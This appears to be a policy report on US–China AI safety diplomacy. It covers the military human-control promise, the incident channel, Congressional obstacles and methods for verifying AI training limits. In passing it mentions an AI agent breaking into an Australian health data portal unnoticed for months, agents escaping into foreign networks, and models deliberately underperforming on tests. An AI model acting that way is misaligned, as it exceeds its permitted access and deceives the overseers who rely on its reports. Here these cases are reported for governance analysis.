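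The promise Bessent described may be real even though China has not mentioned it. After the 2024 summit in Lima, the statement that military AI should be developed in a prudent and responsible way appeared only in the American readout. In October 2026, CCTV News listed that point among the things Xi had confirmed in Lima. Beijing may similarly come to accept Bessent's account of Shenzhen. Until it does, a Chinese official could deny the promise without contradicting anything his government has published. The US reporting rules may also not cover the promise, because it is only oral.

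At the APEC summit that week, however, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence, though he also said that "we have to be careful." These positions are consistent if he objects to international rules for American companies but would make a deal with Xi about how governments behave. He has not explained that distinction, though, and guardrails that did not cover companies would not affect most AI development.

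The two governments were also in a new dispute over chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with this competition. He also said American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

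### The declaration with Putin

After their own talks, Trump and Xi met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and the three leaders issued a short declaration that does not mention AI. It reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but sets no date for the first meeting. The full text is in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

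This was an obvious chance to extend the 2024 promise on human control of nuclear launch to Russia, since the other two leaders' governments had already accepted it. Nobody has explained why the promise is missing. Russia may have objected, or none of the three leaders may have raised it during a hurried day of meetings.

Even with the sentence, the declaration would have been weak. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. China also still rejected the three-way talks on nuclear reductions that Trump wanted.

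### How much would the military promise forbid?

Bessent described the promise in different ways in the same interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He then said that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

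The first version covers every military decision that AI makes, while the last covers only the launch of a large operation, so the scope of the agreement depends on which version the presidents meant.

| Example | "Any military decisions" | Launching a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|
| A warship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile | Forbidden, unless switching on the automatic mode counts as involvement | Allowed |
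| A general orders an offensive, and drones choose their own targets | Probably forbidden | Allowed, because a person launched the operation |
| An AI system starts a large cyberattack without an order | Forbidden | Forbidden only if a cyberattack counts as a major operation |
| An officer approves 100 targets an hour from an AI system's list | Allowed | Allowed |

The narrow version would change little, since no general staff is likely to let software start a war. The broad version would forbid some defensive weapons that navies already use because a person often cannot react quickly enough to stop a missile. A workable rule would have to fall between them and say which decisions need a person.

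It would also have to define involvement. The officer in the last example has 36 seconds for each target, which is enough to press a button but not to check the evidence. The Lima statement used a stronger phrase, "human control over the decision", but applied only to nuclear weapons.

The cargo ship case shows why a person's involvement may not be enough. People were involved throughout, since an analyst used the chatbot, commanders prepared the boarding and troops would have carried it out. If the senior analyst had not reread the report, the United States could have boarded a Chinese ship on false evidence without breaking any version of the promise Bessent described.

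Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. A rule requiring someone to check the original evidence before troops use force might prevent this, at least when there is time, but a rule that only requires human involvement would not.

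### What the incident channel still lacks

The channel is further along than the military promise, because both governments have committed to it in writing. But neither has published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. It is also unclear whether it would cover the cargo ship case, in which the AI system worked as designed but gave a wrong answer.

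Bessent described the US proposal as covering incidents related to national security. According to Huxiu's commentary, the two sides disagree about who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report, and China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone. The commentary cites no source for this, but the disagreement is plausible because each government would want to hear about the other's failures without disclosing its own.

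It is also unclear who would answer calls on the channel, and Huxiu says China has not named a body to take them. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but finance officials are unlikely to be the right people to call about a runaway cyberattack. Rudd said he understood that the channel was already running, but in November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. At most, officials may have exchanged some contact details.

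The hardest problem may be that governments often do not know about an incident. In June 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI got into an Australian government health data portal. CCTV News reports that OpenAI discovered this only in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, the White House could not have warned Beijing in June because it would not have known. The channel therefore depends on how quickly AI companies notice incidents and report them to their own governments.

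A channel could still help once the victim had noticed. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. A channel would let the accused government say so quickly. The victim could judge that denial more easily if it came with logs of what the agents had done, but neither government has promised to share them.

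### The record of US–China hotlines

The United States and China already have several crisis lines, but China has often not used them when they were most needed. In 1998 they agreed to set up a direct line between their presidents. On 1 April 2001, a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the American crew to land at a Chinese base. American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would discuss the collision.

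In 2008 the two defence ministries added a telephone link of their own. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

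A better telephone would not have helped in 2023, because the equipment worked. China's leaders chose not to talk, either because they wanted to show anger or because they had not yet settled what to say. They have also suspended military contacts to punish Washington. In August 2022, China cancelled several sets of talks between the two militaries after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and it agreed to restore them only when Xi met Biden in November 2023.

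Other calls have gone through. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Milley told him that none was coming, and called again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. Both times he was calling to reassure China, which had every reason to listen, and there was no recent collision or shooting to argue about.

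An AI channel would probably work best in the same circumstances. If an American company's AI agents accidentally escaped into Chinese networks, China would want to know, and the United States would want to tell it before it retaliated. If an incident looked deliberate or embarrassed the leadership, the call might go unanswered, as it did in 2023. The Moscow hotline avoided part of this problem because it carried written messages, which a government could read before deciding how to reply.

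The two militaries are also working on a separate memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which the Chinese list from September says they will conclude "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. A case like the cargo ship could fall under either the memorandum or the AI channel, and calling the wrong office would waste time.

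### Is this progress?

Li Yan (2026) argues in *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* that the September summit was a real step forward. Li directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research body in Beijing. Li describes AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma and suggests that the dialogue could lead to a warning system and shared limits on especially dangerous conduct.

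The best evidence for this view is Trump's shift between September, when he wanted to leave AI where it was, and November, when he was announcing joint guardrails. The talks have also continued through a change of president, and senior officials with regular access to both leaders now run them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to have these discussions. But Chan also thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

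Sceptics can point out that almost nothing has happened yet. NPR concluded that the November trip had mostly produced agreements to keep talking. No official has named an AI system, weapon or company that would operate differently because of the three summits. A president who tells voters that he has agreed on guardrails with China may also reduce the pressure for rules that would have some effect.

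The sceptics have the better case on the military promise and the guardrails, which so far consist of remarks to the press. The incident channel deserves more credit, because it requires little of either government and both have an interest in not mistaking an accident for an attack. The two governments could easily show that the channel is real by each naming the office that answers and announcing that they had exchanged a test message.

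The dialogue is part of the trade talks, which gives it regular meetings, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December. As of late November, neither government had published a draft of the guardrails or a date for opening the channel.

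## What happens when Congress or the public is unconvinced?

Congress can obstruct a deal it never voted on. It can refuse to fund the deal, pass laws that conflict with it, or make the president submit it for review. Members can also tell the other government that the next president may abandon it. Voters have less direct influence, and most don't closely follow the details of arms agreements.

A president can veto a bill that restricts a deal, so opponents often put the restrictions in annual spending bills, which the president can rarely veto without shutting down part of the government.

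### Refusing to pay

Congress has used this method against cooperation with China since 2011. The Wolf Amendment restricts bilateral work with China by NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) describes it as a recurring part of NASA's spending laws.

The text for the 2026 budget year (Congressional Record, 2026) forbids the two agencies to use their money even to "develop, design, plan" a bilateral policy or programme with China. They can proceed if they certify that an activity will not give China technology or information that affects US national or economic security, and that it will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has directly linked to human rights violations. They must first consult the FBI, then send Congress the certification at least 30 days before the activity.

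A notice requirement like the Wolf Amendment's could cripple an AI incident channel, because nobody can give 30 days' notice of an emergency. The amendment does not cover the Treasury, which leads the current AI talks with China, but Congress could add the Treasury in a future spending bill.

The executive branch disputes Congress's power to restrict diplomacy in this way. In 2011 the White House science office hosted Chinese officials for talks on innovation policy despite the ban. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that Congress could not use spending limits to stop the president's chosen representatives from conducting diplomacy, but the Government Accountability Office concluded that the science office had broken the law.

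Congress renews the Wolf Amendment every year, and the ban continues until enough legislators agree to drop it. It has stayed in place since its sponsor left Congress in 2015 and through several changes of president. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* reports that officials were still arguing over its repeal almost 15 years after it became law. A NASA bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) contains its own section restricting money for some activities involving China.

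Congress can also stop a president from carrying out a treaty before the Senate approves it. The same 2026 text bars the agencies it funds from spending money to implement the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers international sales of conventional weapons, until the Senate consents.

### Demanding a review of the Iran deal

While the Obama administration was still negotiating the nuclear deal with Iran, Congress passed the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, with a 98–1 vote in the Senate. The act covered any nuclear agreement with Iran "regardless of whether it is legally binding or not", so Obama could not avoid the review by calling the deal a political commitment.

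The act constrained Obama because he needed to lift sanctions that Congress had imposed. It barred him from lifting them during the review, which lasted 30 days, or 60 if the text arrived between 10 July and 7 September. If both houses passed a resolution of disapproval, he had to wait 12 more days, and another 10 if he vetoed it. The secretary of state also had to assess whether the United States could detect violations, assuming that Iran would hide them by every means the deal did not expressly prohibit.

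However, the deal could begin without a vote in Congress. To block it, opponents had to pass the resolution of disapproval, which the act did not protect from a filibuster, the extended debate that usually takes 60 senators to end. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate and 42 voted against, so the resolution failed and Obama did not need to veto it. As a treaty, the deal would have needed 67 votes in a Senate where 58 members had voted to advance the resolution against it.

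Congress had another chance two years later. The act required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that suspending sanctions served US security. If he did not, congressional leaders had 60 days to introduce a bill restoring the sanctions. The Senate could debate that bill for no more than ten hours, so a simple majority could pass it. Donald Trump refused to certify the deal in October 2017. Republicans controlled both houses but let the deadline pass, and Trump left the deal himself the following May.

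Congress therefore neither blocked the deal nor ended it. Some members who had opposed it in 2015 may not have wanted to be responsible for ending an agreement that inspectors said Iran was keeping.

A review law for AI would work best if the president offered China something Congress controls, such as access to advanced chips. Congress could then freeze the export licences until it had studied the deal. Congress would have little to freeze if the two governments had agreed only to warn each other of accidents.

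### Warning the other government

Members of Congress can also undermine confidence in a deal without passing anything. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators, led by Tom Cotton of Arkansas, published an open letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen." Iran's foreign minister dismissed the letter as propaganda, and Iran accepted the deal four months later.

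The warning was accurate, but it did not cause the withdrawal, since Trump had his own objections. It probably did more to lower what Iran expected to gain from restraint. As in the earlier model of mutual restraint, a government that believes such a warning has less reason to keep its promise. It also has more reason to ask for its benefits early and delay its own concessions.

### Why a hawk can sell a deal more cheaply

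A president who wants to reassure Congress may have to give its members something. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) uses a mathematical model and four historical cases to explain why some presidents have to give more than others. In the model, hawks care more than doves about gaining an advantage over foreign rivals and less about spending at home.

A leader's payoff from military spending is

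U = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f).

Here m is the share of US resources that goes to the military, f is the rival's share, and g measures how hawkish the leader is. The first part is what remains for everything else, and the second is the value of the US share of whatever the two countries are competing over.

Suppose both countries spend 20% of their resources on their militaries, and a treaty would cut both to 10%. The table compares a more hawkish president (g = 0.8) with a more dovish one (g = 0.45). These numbers are only illustrative.

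| President | No treaty | Both countries cut | The rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hawkish | 1.200 | 1.300 | 1.167 |
| More dovish | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |

A hawkish president and a dovish president both want the treaty if the rival will comply. If the rival will cheat, the hawk is better off without it, but the dove still prefers it because the dove wanted to cut military spending anyway. Senators usually know less than the president about the rival. They can infer from a hawk's signature that the president expects compliance, but a dove's signature does not help them judge whether the treaty is safe.

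A dovish president can get round this problem by winning over a senator who understands defence and has a reputation for toughness. That senator can ask for something in return, usually more spending on weapons the treaty does not limit. Even when everyone knows about this concession, other senators can learn something from its size, because an expert who cares about national security would demand much more to support a dangerous treaty than a safe one. Kreps and colleagues call the concession the ratification premium.

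They compare two pairs of agreements, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Agreement | President | What the president offered | Senate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | Weapons he already wanted, and support for the Jackson amendment | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | A defence increase of about 4%, after proposing 3% | No vote |
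| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | Almost nothing | Unanimous |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | About $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons | 71–26 |

Carter wanted Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia whom colleagues trusted on defence, to endorse the SALT II treaty. Nunn and two other senators asked for military spending to rise by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation. Carter resisted at first, but on 12 December 1979 he agreed to about 4%. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and after that no acceptable concession could make the treaty look safe. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in August.

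The difference is clearest in the later pair, the Moscow Treaty and New START. The Moscow Treaty's limit of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads was not far above New START's. Obama's officials contacted the Republican senator Jon Kyl about New START at least 30 times and promised much of the money he wanted. Kyl still withdrew his support, and the administration turned to another Republican, Bob Corker. Michael McFaul, who advised Obama on Russia, said legislators "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could."

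Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Relations with Moscow were worse in 1979 than in 1972, and Russia had invaded Georgia before Obama negotiated New START. New START also created new inspection rules for senators to examine, while the Moscow Treaty relied on existing ones. Republican presidents may have an easier time simply because their own party supports them and most Democrats already favor arms control. The model treats partisan opposition much like hawkishness, and the two are hard to separate in practice.

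Hawks who have an advantage at home can still end up with a bad international deal, or none. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) argues that hawks can bargain harder after an election because they can credibly threaten to walk away. But if voters choose candidates with that in mind, a hawk may reject a deal that would benefit both countries or, in extreme cases, accept a worse one than a dove would.

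The concessions needed to win over Congress could be harder to make for AI than for nuclear weapons. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the extra defence spending that Carter and Obama offered to win support for arms control treaties. Many critics of China in Congress want tighter controls on chips, which would directly hurt China, whose cooperation the president needs.

### Do voters punish a broken promise?

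Most voters know little about the agreements presidents negotiate. In December 2010, just before the vote on New START, the Pew Research Center found that a majority of Americans supported the treaty. But 52% had heard only a little about it and 31% had heard nothing, according to figures that Kreps and colleagues cite. Support in such polls may reflect a general liking for cooperation that would weaken once opponents began to campaign.

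Survey experiments give some evidence that voters dislike leaders who break their word. In a 2007 study, the political scientist Michael Tomz described to Americans a president who threatened to defend an invaded country and then did nothing. They disapproved of him more than of a president who stayed out from the start. Neither president intervened, so the difference came from the empty threat.

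In 2014 Stephen Chaudoin published a similar experiment on trade agreements. People without strong views on trade objected more when they learned that a policy would break an agreement, while people with strong views mostly judged the policy itself. Voters with firm opinions about China or AI might therefore care little that a president had broken a promise to Xi Jinping.

Neither experiment compared a treaty with an informal understanding. Few voters seem likely to distinguish "shall" from "intends to". They might pay more attention to whether the president made a public promise, which a president can do in a joint statement as well as in a treaty. A secret or vague promise would be easier to break without political damage, because opponents would struggle to show what the president had promised.

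Polls show broad support for regulating AI at home. In August 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough; 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

These answers do not show that Americans want a deal with China. Someone who supports testing American models may still oppose a joint limit if China might cheat, and neither question mentioned that risk. Both surveys also predate the AI incidents of 2026, which may have increased public concern. A more useful poll would describe the limit, explain how the United States would check China's compliance, and ask whether support depended on those checks.

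### What senators wanted in September 2026

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump met Xi in Washington, 17 Democratic senators wrote to ask him for a more ambitious agreement. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led the letter. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a release from the committee's Democrats, describes it as a call for a formal agreement. The senators asked the two governments to discuss:

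- standards for developing and testing advanced models;
- oversight and monitoring of those models;
- human control over autonomous systems;
- technical ways to verify compliance.

US senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They linked the idea to preventing the use of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and compared the task with US–Soviet nuclear negotiations. A request to consider a pause is much weaker than a demand for one. "Formal agreement" could mean either a treaty or an executive agreement.

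The letter is good evidence that some members of Congress think Trump is doing too little, but it does not show that a treaty could pass. Fewer than half of the 47 senators who were Democrats or their allies signed it, and no Republican did. Even with all 47 votes, a treaty would have needed 20 Republicans in a full Senate.

Many Democrats also distrust Trump's dealings with China. After the May summit in Beijing, the Senate Foreign Relations Democrats said dialogue was important but that Trump had failed to advance American interests. Traders Union's *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats criticize Trump-Xi summit over Taiwan, trade and AI* reports that they saw possible value in talks on keeping advanced models from non-state groups but did not want those talks to weaken American controls on technology.

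Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, held a news conference with Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim on the day of Van Hollen's letter. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi. IANS reports that Schumer wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Warren also signed Van Hollen's letter, which asked for an agreement. Her positions are consistent, since a government can limit a rival's hardware while negotiating safety rules, but China may not want to discuss those rules while the limits are in place.

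Not all Republicans opposed talks. Steve Daines, a Republican from Montana, supported engagement with Xi as long as the United States continued to lead in AI, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump and Xi to make an AI treaty before competition caused people to lose control of the technology.

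The two parties agree more clearly on chips. In November 2025 Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced a resolution supporting American "primacy in artificial intelligence" and limits on China's access to advanced chips. Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025) lists Cotton, who organised the 2015 letter to Iran, among the resolution's sponsors. The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) says he and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, led 16 senators in another resolution in May 2026, on the wider threat from China. Such resolutions do not bind the president, but they show where a deal would probably meet opposition from both parties.

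### Who is the obstacle now?

The president is currently a larger obstacle to a binding agreement than Congress, because he has neither asked Congress to approve one nor explained what his joint guardrails with China would restrict. Because there is no text, nobody can know how many Republican senators would support one.

If Trump negotiated limits on AI, he might be unusually well placed to win support for them. He opposes most international regulation of AI, so senators could infer that he would accept restrictions only if he thought they served American interests. By the same reasoning, a Democratic president who had campaigned for an AI pause would probably need a respected China hawk to vouch for the deal.

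Trump does not have the same credibility on chips. In November 2025, Democratic senators accused him of trading away export controls for "quick handshake deals" (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*). Senators who believe he would give up an American advantage to settle a trade dispute cannot take his signature as proof that a bargain is safe.

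The Trump administration has since moved towards its critics. It tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said afterwards that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi still met Trump and discussed AI. Beijing may therefore be willing to cooperate modestly on safety despite some chip controls, although it might refuse a burdensome limit on its own AI development while facing the same controls.

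The public does not appear to be blocking an agreement, but it is not forcing Trump to reach one. Voters who have heard little about the talks will not punish him for failing to produce a draft. Congress would become the main obstacle if he submitted a treaty, or if an informal deal offered China chips that Republicans and Democrats both wanted to withhold.

### Would an informal deal make a law more likely?

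Supporters of informal deals can argue that a working arrangement gives sceptics evidence that a debate cannot. The treaty limiting nuclear tests offers some support for this. The Senate consented to it by 98 votes to none in 1990, 14 years after both governments had informally promised to respect it. The end of the Cold War also helped, so years of restraint alone may not have persuaded the senators.

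The Iran deal shows that good results may not be enough to preserve an agreement. Republican leaders still regarded it as Obama's project, regardless of what inspectors reported. Supporters had enough votes to keep Congress from blocking the deal, but too few Republicans backed it to protect it from the next president.

An informal AI deal could also reduce the pressure for legislation. A president could point to talks with China when asked why companies still faced no binding limits, and legislators could wait to see what the talks produced. The 17 senators anticipated this problem and, IANS reports, wanted Congress and AI companies to keep working on safeguards at home while the governments negotiated.

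Trump's understandings with Xi may be safer from a partisan reversal than Obama's Iran deal was. The Democrats who criticise Trump mostly want stronger rules, so a Democratic successor would have less reason to abandon an incident channel than Trump had to abandon the Iran deal. But that successor would probably have to offer the Senate more than Trump would to get a binding version approved, because Trump could rely on his own party's loyalty and on Democrats who already want an agreement.

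## Which AI commitments could these instruments carry?

Executive agreements and informal understandings could cover AI commitments that governments can keep through their own officials and armed forces, such as human control of nuclear launch or a channel for reporting accidents. They are poorly suited to limiting which AI models private companies may train, because a US president has no clear power to impose such limits at home and a rival government would struggle to verify compliance.

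Three tests help separate the easier promises from the harder ones: whether the executive can keep the promise with powers it already has, whether the other side can detect a breach early enough to respond, and what a later leader would lose by dropping it.

### Six possible promises

| Promise | US authority | Chinese authority | Could the other side detect a breach in time? | What would a successor lose by leaving? |
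|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Orders to the armed forces | Orders from the Central Military Commission | Probably not | Very little |
| Incident channel | Existing diplomatic powers | Party leadership and State Council | Yes if a call goes unanswered, no if a government hides an incident | The other side's warnings |
| Exchange of model-testing practice | Commerce Department's testing centre | Cyberspace Administration and state-backed institutes | Partly | The other side's methods |
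| Notice of large training runs | Possibly the Defense Production Act | A new reporting rule or a party instruction | Often only after the model's release | The other side's notices |
| Security of model weights | Export controls and government contracts, but no general statute | Export control and cybersecurity laws | Rarely | Very little |
| Cap or pause on private training | None without a new statute | Party or government order | Only at large sites | The rival's restraint |

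A US president can carry out a promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear launch decisions by ordering the armed forces to do so. As chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, Xi can give the same order. As with the Lima statement, neither government could easily detect a breach by the other. Publishing the order would make the promise slightly more durable, because a later president would find it harder to drop the rule unnoticed.

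The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up needs staff and a secure line, but no new law. Getting companies to report incidents is harder. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a wave of state laws covering such reports. The federal government could also make prompt reporting a condition of its contracts, though that would not bind companies without federal contracts. In China, rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. A president who closed the channel would lose China's warnings and a quick way to explain an accident at an American company to Beijing.

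The two governments could also exchange model-testing methods without new legislation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already tests models with their developers' consent. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining the most advanced models before release. China's Cyberspace Administration has reviewed public AI services since 2023.

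Each side would know whether it had received the other's documents, but not whether the other had held back its best tests. Some tests are also dangerous to share. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may contain useful instructions. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can already verify agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, provided the sender can tolerate some risk of misuse. Officials could therefore start with less sensitive questions, such as how to tell when a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

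Advance notice of large training runs would require information that only companies have. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report runs that used more than 10^26 operations. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the order showed such reporting was workable, although nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to hide something.

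A president could issue a similar order again, but the act could limit what he passes to Beijing, because it protects information that companies mark as confidential unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence. A short notice giving the size and date of a training run would be easier to defend than one describing the model. A statute requiring the reports would be a safer basis, since most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and critics said Biden's order stretched a law about defence production too far. China would also need a reporting rule, because its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, not training.

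The 1988 agreement on missile launches is an imperfect model for notices of AI training runs, because training is harder to detect. Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a training run can last for months inside an ordinary-looking data centre. The other side might discover a missing notice only when the company released the finished model.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The United States and China could each promise to make developers guard their weights against criminals and terrorists. Export controls give the US government some power to carry out such a promise. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule covering exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but Trump's Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Even that rule covered only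 transfers abroad. Setting security standards for a company's data centre in Texas would require a contract or a new law.

Companies in both countries also publish some of their weights, as DeepSeek did with R1 and OpenAI with gpt-oss-120B. A serious promise would therefore have to say which models were too dangerous to publish. It would also be awkward to verify, because showing an inspector how a company protects its weights would show them how to steal those weights. The promise might still do some good, since developers want to protect their most valuable models anyway, but a successor would lose little by dropping it.

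A cap or pause on private training is the hardest of the six commitments to carry. No statute clearly lets a president forbid an American company to train a model on its own computers. Export controls can keep chips from leaving the country, and emergency economic powers mostly cover dealings with a foreign connection. A president could argue that the Defense Production Act's power to allocate scarce materials extends to advanced chips. But Congress wrote the act to support production, and a company ordered to stop training could bring much the same challenge that the steelmakers won in 1952.

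Chinese leaders face fewer legal obstacles. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. Beijing could probably stop a training run just as abruptly, but Washington would have difficulty finding out whether it had.

### How could either side check?

To verify a limit on AI development, governments need to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. This division comes from the *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The table lists the main ways to locate chips and check how they are used. Its readiness ratings are Ansari's, except the one for satellites.

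| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Where each new chip goes after it leaves the factory | Near-term | Misses chips sold before it began |
| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a known site contains | Usable now | Needs many inspectors and is not continuous |
| Energy monitoring | Whether a site uses as much power as a large AI cluster | Usable now for rough estimates | Cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling |
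| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Reliable above about 10 megawatts | Misses small sites |
| On-chip records | How much computation a chip has done | Needs research | Would take years to reach most chips |

A chip registry would give each advanced chip an identification number and record its movements. Inspectors would have few factories to watch because only a few companies can make the necessary parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

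Officials could also check where a registered chip is by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

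Chips sold before a registry began are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch linked 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It had looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so intelligence agencies could probably do better. Even so, a government that joined an agreement could not be sure where all its rival's chips were.

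Inspectors could already count the chips inside a known data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a less intrusive check for American chips sold abroad, in which an auditor directs an employee with a camera around the building. Export checks could give officials practice with such methods before a wider agreement depended on them.

Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. A meter on each chip could count its operations, and the developer could save copies of a model at intervals so that inspectors could rerun parts of its training. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and owners could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that reliable meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to spread widely. The total, 5.5 to eight years, is longer than a presidential term.

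Another approach is to attach monitoring devices to the cables between existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a cluster's traffic as evidence of what it computed, but the method would not find a cluster that its owner had not declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think states could get some assurance sooner from whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. These need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

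### Why the threshold matters

An agreement would probably define a large training run by its number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The time a run takes is

t = C/(N × r × u).

C is the number of operations, N is the number of chips, r is each chip's maximum speed and u is the share of that speed the developer achieves. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second. The table uses an assumed value of 40% for u.

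| Chips at the site | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites can reliably find a site with 10,000 H100s, which uses about 10 megawatts, but they may miss a site with 1,000. Missing the smaller site hardly matters under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which it would need eight years to exceed, but it could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as limits fell, the search for hidden chips would fail before other parts of verification.

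Better training methods also weaken a limit over time. At the historical rate that MIRI cites, developers each year need a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability. After four years, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^24, and the site with 1,000 chips could train it in 36 days. In the earlier model of mutual restraint, this would make hidden cheating easier every year.

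However, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that operators of small secret sites would still want to use large, monitored clusters, because those contain most of the available computing power. Inspectors reviewing the permitted work there might notice new methods that came from secret research.

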